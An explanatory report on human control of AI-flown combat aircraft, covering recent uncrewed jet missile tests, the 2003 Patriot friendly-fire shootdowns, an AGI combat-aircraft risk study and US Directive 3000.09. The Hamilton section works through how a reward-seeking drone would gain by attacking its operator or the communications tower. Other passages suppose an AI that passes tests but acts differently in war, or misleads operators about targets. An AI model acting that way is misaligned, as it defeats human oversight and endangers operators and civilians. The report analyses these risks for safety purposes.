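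Whoever controls a jet's software could use an update to remove the need for permission to fire, whereas giving the jet the ability to find and track a fast target takes a radar, money and months of testing. The Kızılelma is therefore nearer to a platform-integrated system than the Ghost Bat, even though a person probably authorised its shot. A government trying to judge what another country's jets can do may be able to find out whether they carry a fire-control radar, but would struggle to check their software.

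Removing that rule would not by itself make the Kızılelma a platform-integrated system. Such a system also has to identify its target and make the tactical decisions, and Baykar doesn't claim that the aircraft did either. Yaylali reports that the aircraft's identification friend-or-foe system was active. This system sends a coded radio query, and a correct reply identifies a friendly aircraft. But the lack of a correct reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, because it may be an airliner or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment.

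Using targeting data from another aircraft does not guarantee human control. A Ghost Bat could receive a Super Hornet's track automatically and fire without human approval, while a Kızılelma could require approval for every shot, however good its own radar is. Involving more aircraft gives people more chances to stop an attack only if someone aboard them checks the data before the uncrewed jet uses it.

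### Baykar's plans and the Western preference

Baykar says the Kızılelma will eventually patrol and intercept autonomously in designated airspace, according to The Strategist. The article interprets this as the aircraft choosing its own actions, including when to launch missiles, perhaps in free-fire zones where anything in the air is an allowable target. But "interception" can also mean approaching an unknown aircraft to inspect it, which a jet could do autonomously while still needing human approval to shoot. The article also wrongly treats the Kızılelma's missile shot as the first by any uncrewed aircraft, so its summary of Baykar's plans deserves some caution.

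Baykar has made progress with software-controlled flight. Its *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA STRIKES WITH SUPERSONIC MISSILE* describes a test on 27 December 2025 in which the company's software flew two Kızılelmas in close formation. This required precise coordination but no decision to use a weapon.

Western countries have generally taken a different position. The Strategist predicts that European governments will let such jets shoot only with human permission. It cites Eric Trappier, the head of the French manufacturer Dassault, who wants "controlled and monitored" AI in the drones that will accompany its Rafale fighter. In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* stated that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. This policy puts a human in the loop and is much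 clearer than a promise of "oversight".

General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most critical weapons programmes, described the arrangement differently in the same announcement, saying that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot chooses a particular aircraft and the software carries out the steps to fire at it. They conflict if the pilot only defines an area and a type of target, because the software would then choose which aircraft to attack. Shushnar's account fits the first reading. But a test with a single target cannot show which reading will apply in combat, because the software would fire the same shot whether it was ordered to attack that one aircraft or anything hostile nearby.

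Competition may make the Western position harder to maintain. According to The Strategist, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has acknowledged that fully autonomous enemy aircraft would challenge it. The article also suggests that the Kızılelma could attract buyers who care less about human permission. Baykar says exports made up 90 percent of its 2024 revenue, so its customers' rules may eventually matter more than Turkey's.

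None of the 2026 firings publicly showed a jet choosing its own target. In February Baykar announced that its large propeller-driven drone, the Akıncı, had shot down an aerial target with a different munition. Janes reports that the munition's maker, Roketsan, called this the first air-to-air interception by an armed drone, less than three months after Baykar had claimed a similar first for the Kızılelma. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that both American CCAs were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026 to test how they work alongside existing aircraft.

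### A known target on a firing range

The Kızılelma and the Ghost Bat destroyed drones launched as targets, so, as in Centaur's test over the Baltic, nobody had to work out whose aircraft they were. Neither Baykar nor Boeing reports any jamming, decoys or attempt by the target to escape, and the almost head-on hit near Sinop does not suggest that the drone was turning hard.

A single hit is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system that worked only half the time would still have an even chance of hitting with its first shot, and manufacturers are less eager to announce misses. The hits do show that the jets, missiles and target data worked together at least once, and the teams got there quickly. According to TWZ, the Kızılelma first carried a Gökdoğan in flight only ten days before firing one. The Australian Department of Defence says the Ghost Bat test took nine months from idea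 to shot. This speed suggests that fitting a missile to an uncrewed jet is no longer the hardest part of making one that can fight alone.

If Baykar's "designated airspace" does mean a free-fire zone, commanders would decide in advance that anything flying there was a legitimate target, so the software would not have to identify it. That assumption is safe on a firing range because people keep other aircraft out. Nobody can guarantee that other aircraft will stay out during a war, and the shot near Sinop gave no evidence that the Kızılelma could recognise an airliner or a friendly fighter that strayed in.

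## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003: automatic engagement under human supervision

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. Patriot is ground-based, but an AI-flown combat aircraft might work in much the same way. People set criteria in advance, software uses them to classify whatever the radar detects, and the system can fire automatically while a crew supervises. The shootdowns are the best-documented failures of such a system.

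A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, which keeps a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which the human is only on the loop and the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely.

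When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an engagement. By 2003, stopping them was Patriot's main job. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by the Pentagon's outside advisers, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. It could still defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

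### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq was beginning its descent into Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

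The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

Two IFF modes could have identified the Tornado. The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working, but the Tornado's was not, most likely because of a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, which the inquiry thought might explain the missing codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them might not have saved the Tornado if a power failure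 had disabled both modes.

The poor communications also left the Patriot crew without a wider picture of the airspace, which might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The planners of the route home had not allowed for the Patriot batteries' positions. The Tornado's crew could not use the procedure for aircraft without working IFF because they did not know theirs had failed.

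If the crew had waited, they probably would not have fired, because the software was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to engage early and trust the system. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry blamed the rules for being too weak to prevent such a mistake. Most of what went wrong followed from other people's earlier decisions about criteria, rules, training and routes.

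### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that the F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar. Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) reports that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery and that nobody was hurt.

The battery may not have been about to fire. A Washington Post report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003) says it had "prepared to fire", while the Defense Science Board says only that the aircraft's pilot mistook it for an enemy missile system and attacked. If so, the misidentification that led to the shot was human. Pilots had reason to be nervous, though. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on allied aircrews who made violent manoeuvres and frantic radio calls to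 get Patriot radars to break their lock.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley writes that they had crews leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned them to ready.

Soon after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq, when the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when nearby Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, known as ghost tracks.

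Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with the battalion before and during the invasion, used Army sources to reconstruct what the crew of its Echo Battery saw in *Blue On Blue* (2004). The screen showed an enemy missile, a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. Several batteries were tracking the missile, and battalion headquarters confirmed it. The crew had only seconds, and the interceptors left before anyone could press the tab that would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

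The tactical director at headquarters had ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. He either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher would fire once it was ready. An interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched for it with its own seeker, found an F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

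The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from U.S. Central Command, in which operators at two batteries and the command centre mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. Data recorders might have shown whether the director meant to fire, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's were working.

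Central Command also found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". If Ding's explanation is right, that confidence was misplaced, because several radars following one aircraft created the ghost track, and the same fault made the batteries' reports agree. IFF could not expose the error either, since a ballistic missile would not be expected to answer a query. The speed check, the comparison between batteries and the standby procedure all failed as safeguards. The standby procedure did include a human decision before the launch, but by Hawley's account the person making it thought he was deciding something else.

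### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, often because the machine has usually been right. Hawley calls the result "automation misuse" and considers it a major contributor to both shoot-downs. The Army asked his laboratory to investigate after Major General Michael Vane wrote to ask how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

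Hawley argues that people mostly can't supervise such a system effectively. They are poor at watching a system that rarely needs them, and when something goes wrong, they have to work out what is happening before they can act. The Army had made this harder by shortening training after 1991, reducing the experience of its crews and teaching them rote drills. In his view, a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the crew officially counts as human control.

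Automation bias explains the shootdown of the F/A-18 better than that of the Tornado. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado checked for an IFF reply, and the lack of one supported the software's classification. A more sceptical crew would have had little reason to hold fire except the chance that waiting might help. Echo Battery had a useful check available but almost no time to make it.

Riggs reports that the second F/A-18 also turned into a missile symbol on the screen of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they had time to examine the flight data and waited while they did so. The jet survived. The next day, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 missiles at once. Its officers had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and held their fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft,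 but if one had been a real missile, holding fire could have been as deadly as their earlier trust in the system.

### How a low error rate produced many wrong shots

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the war. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which amounts to one for every 20,500 flights (about 0.005 percent) but 18 percent of its eleven engagements.

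Both figures describe the same performance. The share of engagements that are mistakes is

(F × e) / (F × e + M)

where F is the number of friendly flights, e is the chance that a flight ends in a mistaken engagement, and M is the number of real missiles engaged. Here F × e is 41,000 × 1/20,500, which is 2, and M is 9, so the share is 2/11. Had Patriot engaged 200 real missiles with the same error rate, only 2 of 202 engagements, about 1 percent, would have been mistakes. With one real missile, the share would have been two out of three. The software would have been equally accurate in all of these wars.

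When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, misidentifying even a tiny fraction of the aircraft can make them a large share of the targets the system classifies as hostile. This is known as the base-rate problem. The Board put the ratio at about 4,000 to 1 (its own figures give nearly 4,600). It also noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, in which nearly every object displayed as a missile would be one. With only nine real missiles in Iraq, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights, 1/22 of its actual rate, to keep mistaken engagements to 1 percent of the total.

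The figures are rough because many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others crossed several radars' fields of view. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation was lower still. Two losses are also too few to establish a rate. If the system's true average were two losses per war of this size, about one war in seven would have none by chance, and about one in seven would have four or more. Ding gives the share as three of 12, but he includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

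The figure of one in 20,500 could easily reassure someone approving such a system before a war. But a crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know how likely that symbol is to be wrong, which depends on how many enemies turn up, and nobody knows that in advance. An AI-flown fighter patrolling a tense border in peacetime would face an extreme version of this problem. It might see thousands of airliners and no attackers, in which case any shot it took would be a mistake.

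Demanding stronger evidence before firing would reduce these mistakes but might let real missiles through. In 1991, a software timing error prevented a Patriot battery from stopping a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Hawley accepts that only a highly automated system could cope with a large missile attack.

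### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held engagement authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

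The Board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and improving the connections between air-defence systems. It also wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The British decided to test every aircraft's IFF after take-off and to modify the Tornado's IFF so that any failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

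The Army added more oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley found that training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Similar errors recurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script.

The Army had known about some of the problems before the war. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Ding cites the analyst Paul Scharre's finding that tests had also shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor told crews about it in training. Pentagon policy now requires a review before many autonomous weapons are fielded, but a review can prevent such failures only if someone acts on the results.

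### Human crews make mistakes too

Supporters of automation can reply that people also misidentify aircraft, sometimes when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

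About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, longer than either Patriot crew had, so extra time does not guarantee a correct identification. Ding blames much of the error on Aegis's design. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings in their heads during a fight. An engineer who had served in Vietnam had pushed for the missing indicator in the 1970s. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft that was landing far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received the American aircraft's data.

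The *Vincennes* case is therefore good evidence that human approval can fail even when the sensors are right, but weaker evidence that removing the crew would have been safer. Deferring to the machine would have helped the *Vincennes* crew judge the airliner's altitude, but it would not have changed the outcome for the Tornado. Both crews needed a quick way to check the classification against independent information.

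A more recent mistake may have been made in a fighter's cockpit. In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, later reports, which CENTCOM had not confirmed, suggested that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three while responding to drones. If so, having a pilot at the scene did not prevent the same error from happening three times.

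## A risk assessment of a combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence

*When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) assesses the risks of an uncrewed combat aircraft system run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. AGI did not exist at the time, so the researchers, who specialise in human factors (the study of how people and machines work together), imagined a future system and looked for ways it could go wrong. Investigators reconstructed the Patriot failures after three airmen had died, but this assessment was an attempt to find the failures of a much more capable system before anyone builds it. The researchers sorted the risks into five categories and concluded that existing safety processes can deal with most of the risks in only one.

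General ability would set this aircraft apart from earlier designs. PHANG-MAN could only dogfight, and Byrnes limited the FQ-X to air combat. An AGI ordered to keep enemy bombers away from a city might decide that the best way was to destroy their fuel depot, then plan the raid itself. It would be making operational as well as tactical decisions, and the commander who gave the order would find it harder to predict the consequences.

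Salmon and colleagues treat the aircraft as part of a sociotechnical system, which includes people and organisations as well as equipment. An AGI aircraft would need developers to train the AI, commanders to set its missions, ground crews to arm and maintain it, and officials to decide whether it could enter service. A failure could begin with any of them, as the loss of the Tornado began partly with planners who ignored the positions of the Patriot batteries.

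### Breaking a purpose or function

The first method, Work Domain Analysis-Broken Nodes, starts with a map of a system's purposes and resources. *Work Domain Analysis*, a report by Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, explains the mapping with the example of a home, because everyone knows how one works.

Such a map usually has five levels. In a map of a home's heating, the top level might be the purpose, keeping the family comfortable. The second level holds the values people use to judge the result, such as safety and low bills. The third holds the functions, such as warming the bedrooms, and the fourth holds the processes that make them possible, such as heating and circulating water. The boiler, pump and thermostat are at the bottom. Each item is a node, with lines connecting it upwards to the reasons for having it and downwards to the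 things that make it work.

The analyst then supposes that one node has failed and follows the lines to see what else is affected. If the pump breaks, the bedrooms go cold and the system no longer serves its purpose. If the thermostat sticks in the "on" position, the house stays warm but the bills rise. Anyone who checked only whether the house was warm would miss the second failure.

Two years before the main study, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, applied Broken Nodes to an imagined aircraft of the same kind. They concluded that the most critical risks came from an AGI that undermined the system's other values in pursuing its goals, or that became too intelligent for people to manage, and that poor performance was less critical. For example, on a map of a combat aircraft, the node for destroying enemy air defences could be working perfectly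 while the node for protecting civilians had failed.

### Breaking a link

The second method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork-Broken Links, maps a system as three networks: the people and machines that communicate, the tasks that depend on one another, and the pieces of information that belong together. The analyst removes a link and works out which people and tasks no longer get what they need.

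In *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, Stanton and Harvey (2016) assessed risk in a Royal Navy training exercise in which a frigate's crew had to detect a Hawk jet flying low towards them, imitating a sea-skimming missile. Risk assessments usually work from lists of human errors, but Stanton and Harvey wanted to trace how a failure to pass on information would affect the whole system. Roberts, in *Go with the information flow*, explains that breaking links in the exercise's networks showed where it was resilient and where it was vulnerable.

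Suppose the frigate's radar operator detects the jet but his report never reaches the officer who directs the ship's defences. The operator has done his job, and the officer is acting sensibly on what he knows, yet nobody responds to the threat. A list of individual errors might not explain this failure. If the missing message is instead the one that identifies the jet as part of an exercise, the Hawk's pilot is in danger rather than the ship.

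The Patriot shootdowns suggest what this method would catch. An analyst who removed the link between a battery and its headquarters would probably have noticed that the battery could end up without IFF codes or a wider picture of the airspace, as happened before the Tornado was shot down. The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to catch, because the links carried both a false missile track between batteries and headquarters and the order to bring the launchers to ready. The analyst would have had to ask what happens when a link delivers wrong information, or an order that the sender and receiver understand differently. That question matters even more with an AGI, which could mislead its operators over links that work perfectly.

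Combinations of failures are also hard to cover. A system with 30 links has 30 possible single breaks, but 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The Tornado was lost after several things went wrong together. An analyst who broke one link at a time could find each of those failures and still miss the danger of the combination.

### The five categories of risk

Salmon and colleagues call the categories sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. They propose three groups of controls: on the AGI's developers, within the AGI, and in the wider system of people and organisations.

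Sub-optimal performance means that the AGI does its job badly, for example by mistaking a returning friendly jet for a missile. Salmon and colleagues think the armed forces can manage most of these risks through their existing equipment design processes. That is reasonable for a fault that testers can reproduce, but more doubtful for the deliberate deception that Browne and colleagues described, because testers would have to think of the trick before the enemy did.

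Goal alignment risks arise when the AGI competently pursues something other than what people wanted. An AGI told to minimise losses of friendly aircraft might shoot at every unidentified contact before the contact was close enough to fire a missile. Friendly losses would stay low, so the problem could go unnoticed until the AGI shot down an airliner. Developers could test it on missions where its goals conflict, and they could make protecting civilians a limit that no military gain can outweigh, though this would work only if the AGI could recognise civilians.

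With super-intelligence, the AGI becomes too capable for people to manage. A commander might approve an air campaign that he could not evaluate because the AGI's earlier plans had succeeded. A more capable system might also anticipate his attempts to stop it. Controls on developers are especially important here because later restrictions may come too late. Unlike software spread across many computers, an aircraft needs fuel and missiles, and if people supply them, they can refuse. This protection disappears if the AGI also runs the network that assigns ground crews to aircraft, so keeping that network separate from the AGI would be a sensible control in the wider system.

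Over-control is the risk that human restrictions cause a failure. In 2003, an order barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, which could have cost lives if Iraq had launched more missiles. Restrictions can also endanger civilians. If only a commander may cancel an attack, an aircraft that loses its link and then detects a school bus beside the target has no authority to stop. Its designers could avoid this by letting the AGI call off an attack at any time but never start one without permission. Limits written before a mission carry the same risk, because the people who write them cannot foresee every case in which a limit would do harm.

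Enfeeblement means that people lose the ability to do what the AGI does for them. Patriot crews had already shown a mild form of it. As the system did more, the Army trained them less, and they became worse at supervising it. In an air force, leaders could lose even their most basic power, which is to ground the fleet. If a government stopped buying crewed fighters, as Byrnes suggested, and its AGI aircraft then attacked the wrong target, grounding them could leave the country without an air defence, so leaders would be under great pressure to keep flying aircraft they no longer trusted. Keeping some crewed squadrons and making commanders regularly plan operations without the AGI would preserve the option of grounding the fleet, but it would be expensive.

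Salmon and colleagues write that conventional safety management has never encountered goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. This is clearly true of super-intelligence, but less clearly true of goal alignment. Patriot's software followed its criteria when it classified the Tornado as a missile, and the criteria were the problem. An AGI would add the ability to satisfy bad instructions in ways that the people who wrote them had never imagined.

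Only one of the five categories, super-intelligence, requires an AI more capable than people. The other four could affect an aircraft with much narrower software, so the study is relevant to aircraft that air forces are already buying.

### Judgments without probabilities

The study's results depend on the capabilities its analysts imagined for the aircraft, the maps they drew and the consequences they expected from each failure. Another team might draw different maps, and there is no accident record to show which team was right.

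*Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) applied three methods to the imagined aircraft and again found that the most critical risks did not come from poor performance. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because largely the same researchers were studying the same kind of system. Six of the eight members of the 2024 team had also reviewed earlier work on AGI risks, so they already had similar dangers in mind when they analysed the aircraft. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), their review covered just 16 articles, which they sorted into six categories. A better test would be to have an independent team produce its own list of risks from the same description.

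The Broken Nodes and Broken Links methods can show that a failure is possible and where it might lead, but not how likely it is. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* explains that probabilities are hard to estimate for advanced AI because many of the risks are unprecedented and there is little historical data. Estimates become even less reliable if a model can detect tests and follow its instructions only during them, since an AGI aircraft could then pass every trial and behave differently in a war.

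Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues think international regulation of autonomous weapons needs a shared way of assessing risk, so they adapt a qualitative framework inspired by the United Nations' climate science panel. The framework could help governments compare their judgments, but it would not supply the missing data either.

The lack of probabilities matters most when a control reduces one risk and increases another. Requiring permission for every shot, for example, makes goal alignment failures less dangerous but over-control more likely. A commander choosing between a strict rule and a loose one needs some idea of how often each would fail, and how badly. The study identifies both dangers, but he cannot use it to decide how strict the rule should be.

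### Colonel Hamilton's drone

A far better-known account of an AI combat aircraft going wrong came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in May 2023, he described a simulation in which a drone turned its weapons on its own operator (Kilian, 2024).

On his blog, the software developer Willison (2023) quoted the society's report of the speech. The drone's mission was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final "go" or "no-go". Training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred option, so the AI treated a no-go as interference and attacked the operator. PC Gamer's *A US Air Force AI drone simulation* quotes a further passage, in which the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it from attacking.

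None of this happened, even in a simulator. The Air Force disputed the account and said Hamilton had been discussing a hypothetical scenario, according to BroBible's *AI Military Drone Attacks Its Human Operator*. Worldcrunch reports that Hamilton soon clarified that the simulation had never run. Willison updated his post to call the story a "thought experiment" designed to illustrate how things could go wrong.

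The reasoning behind the story is sound under certain conditions. Suppose the drone earns one point for each site it destroys, and it finds ten sites. If the operator forbids three of the attacks, the drone earns seven points by obeying him and ten by removing him. If the designers deducted five points for attacking the operator, removing him that way would earn only five. But the drone could still earn all ten by destroying the tower, because the penalty applies only to attacking the operator and doesn't remove the incentive to silence him.

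In Hamilton's scenario, the drone gains from silencing its operator only if a no-go blocks the weapon and silence does not. If the drone could ignore a no-go, attacking anyone but the missile crews would gain it nothing. If it needed a "go" for each site, killing the operator would leave it unable to fire. The scenario therefore works best with a human on the loop, who can veto a strike, rather than a human in the loop, who must approve it. A program learning by trial and error would also need a simulator in which it could attack the operator and then continue the mission.

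Salmon and colleagues would recognise Hamilton's scenario as a goal alignment risk, and it doesn't require general intelligence. The scenario is easier to follow than their analysis because it traces one failure from beginning to end, but it doesn't provide a way to find others. Neither is evidence of how an actual aircraft has behaved. The study made clear that its aircraft was imaginary, whereas many people, including reporters, mistook Hamilton's scenario for a real test.

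The scenario supports a design rule that the weapon should stay locked unless a person approves the particular target, and that losing contact should never count as approval. The U.S. Air Force's stated policy for its CCAs, that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, would meet the first part of that rule if it applies to each target. But an AGI that earned points for destroyed sites could still learn to get its operator's approval by describing doubtful targets as certain.

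## US Directive 3000.09: review before a weapon is fielded

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's general policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to review most of these weapons twice, once before formal development begins and again before the armed forces use them in operations. It does not require a person to approve every engagement, so the Air Force's promise that only a human operator will release a CCA's weapons is stricter than the directive.

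### The text in force in December 2026

The Pentagon first issued the Directive in November 2012. The latest publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January. In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due by 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* treated it as still to come, and no replacement was publicly known by early December. The 2023 text is probably still in force, since an order to revise a policy does not cancel it, but the Pentagon may have issued a successor that attracted little notice.

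Two other changes in 2026 show where Pentagon thinking is heading but do not replace the Directive. In April the Pentagon revised but did not publish its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how forces choose what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on future systems in which AI would start actions while humans monitor them. According to the chapter, the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons, including legal reviews within ten days. His memo left the rules for using those weapons unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

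### What counts as autonomous

The Directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can stop it, so the class includes systems with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. A semi-autonomous system is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank targets and choose when to fire.

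A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a type of aircraft does not. General White's statement that CCAs can fire "within pilot-defined parameters" can therefore be read in two ways. If a pilot selects a flight of four enemy fighters and lets the CCA decide when to shoot, the CCA is acting semi-autonomously. If the pilot tells it to attack any enemy fighter in an area for the next ten minutes, it is acting autonomously, however small the area.

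The directive classifies missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's view. Those tactics depend on the crew knowing what is there. The Patriot crew that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 did not know what was there.

### Human judgment, tests and limits

Weapons of both classes must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Directive does not define "appropriate", but officials reviewing a design must look for human judgment in planning a weapon's use as well as in the use itself. A commander who chooses the area, the hours and the permitted targets might therefore satisfy the requirement without seeing an individual target.

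Pentagon officials have described the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official claims that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The Directive does not use the phrase "in the loop", and its definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that attack with no further human input. Leaders can require a human in the loop for a particular aircraft, as the Air Force does for CCAs, but they could drop that requirement without changing the Directive.

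The Directive's testing requirements are more demanding than any the AI-flown fighters have publicly faced. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, but the Directive gives no number. A single number would be hard to choose because the share of shots fired at the wrong target also depends on how many real enemies appear, as it did with Patriot.

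A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The Directive sets no maximum time, so a commander could in principle intend ten minutes or ten days. As with the safety layers in the test aircraft, software can enforce limits on time and area much more easily than it can detect that it has misidentified a target.

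### The two senior reviews

Each review requires approval from three officials. Formal development begins after early design work and efforts to reduce technical risk. Fielding means making a weapon available for operations, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. An experimental unit can therefore fly a prototype without approval for fielding, but sending the same prototype to war would count as fielding.

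| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and tactics |
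| Time, area and other limits | The design keeps to them, or the weapon stops or seeks operator input | No separate item, but the general testing requirement covers them |
| Harm to non-targets | The design and planned use account for the risk | Test standards reflect the consequences of an unintended engagement |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | Results of those tests, and proof that engineers can correct the software quickly |
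| Monitoring in service | No separate item | A way to detect changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The Pentagon's plan to update CCA software very frequently would put pressure on this review process if the process were ever applied to an autonomous fighter. Officials must show before fielding that they can reprogram the weapon quickly, but later changes require tests to confirm that safety features still work. A new version must also repeat both senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

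The Directive does not define how large a difference has to be to count as substantial. The comparison is with the version that officials approved, so fifty small updates should count together even if none matters much alone. Somebody has to keep track of the total, but a unit that receives a corrected version every morning may think only about what has changed since the day before. Replacing one company's mission software with another's would be easier to recognise as a substantial change, unless officials had approved both programs in advance.

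### Exemptions and waivers

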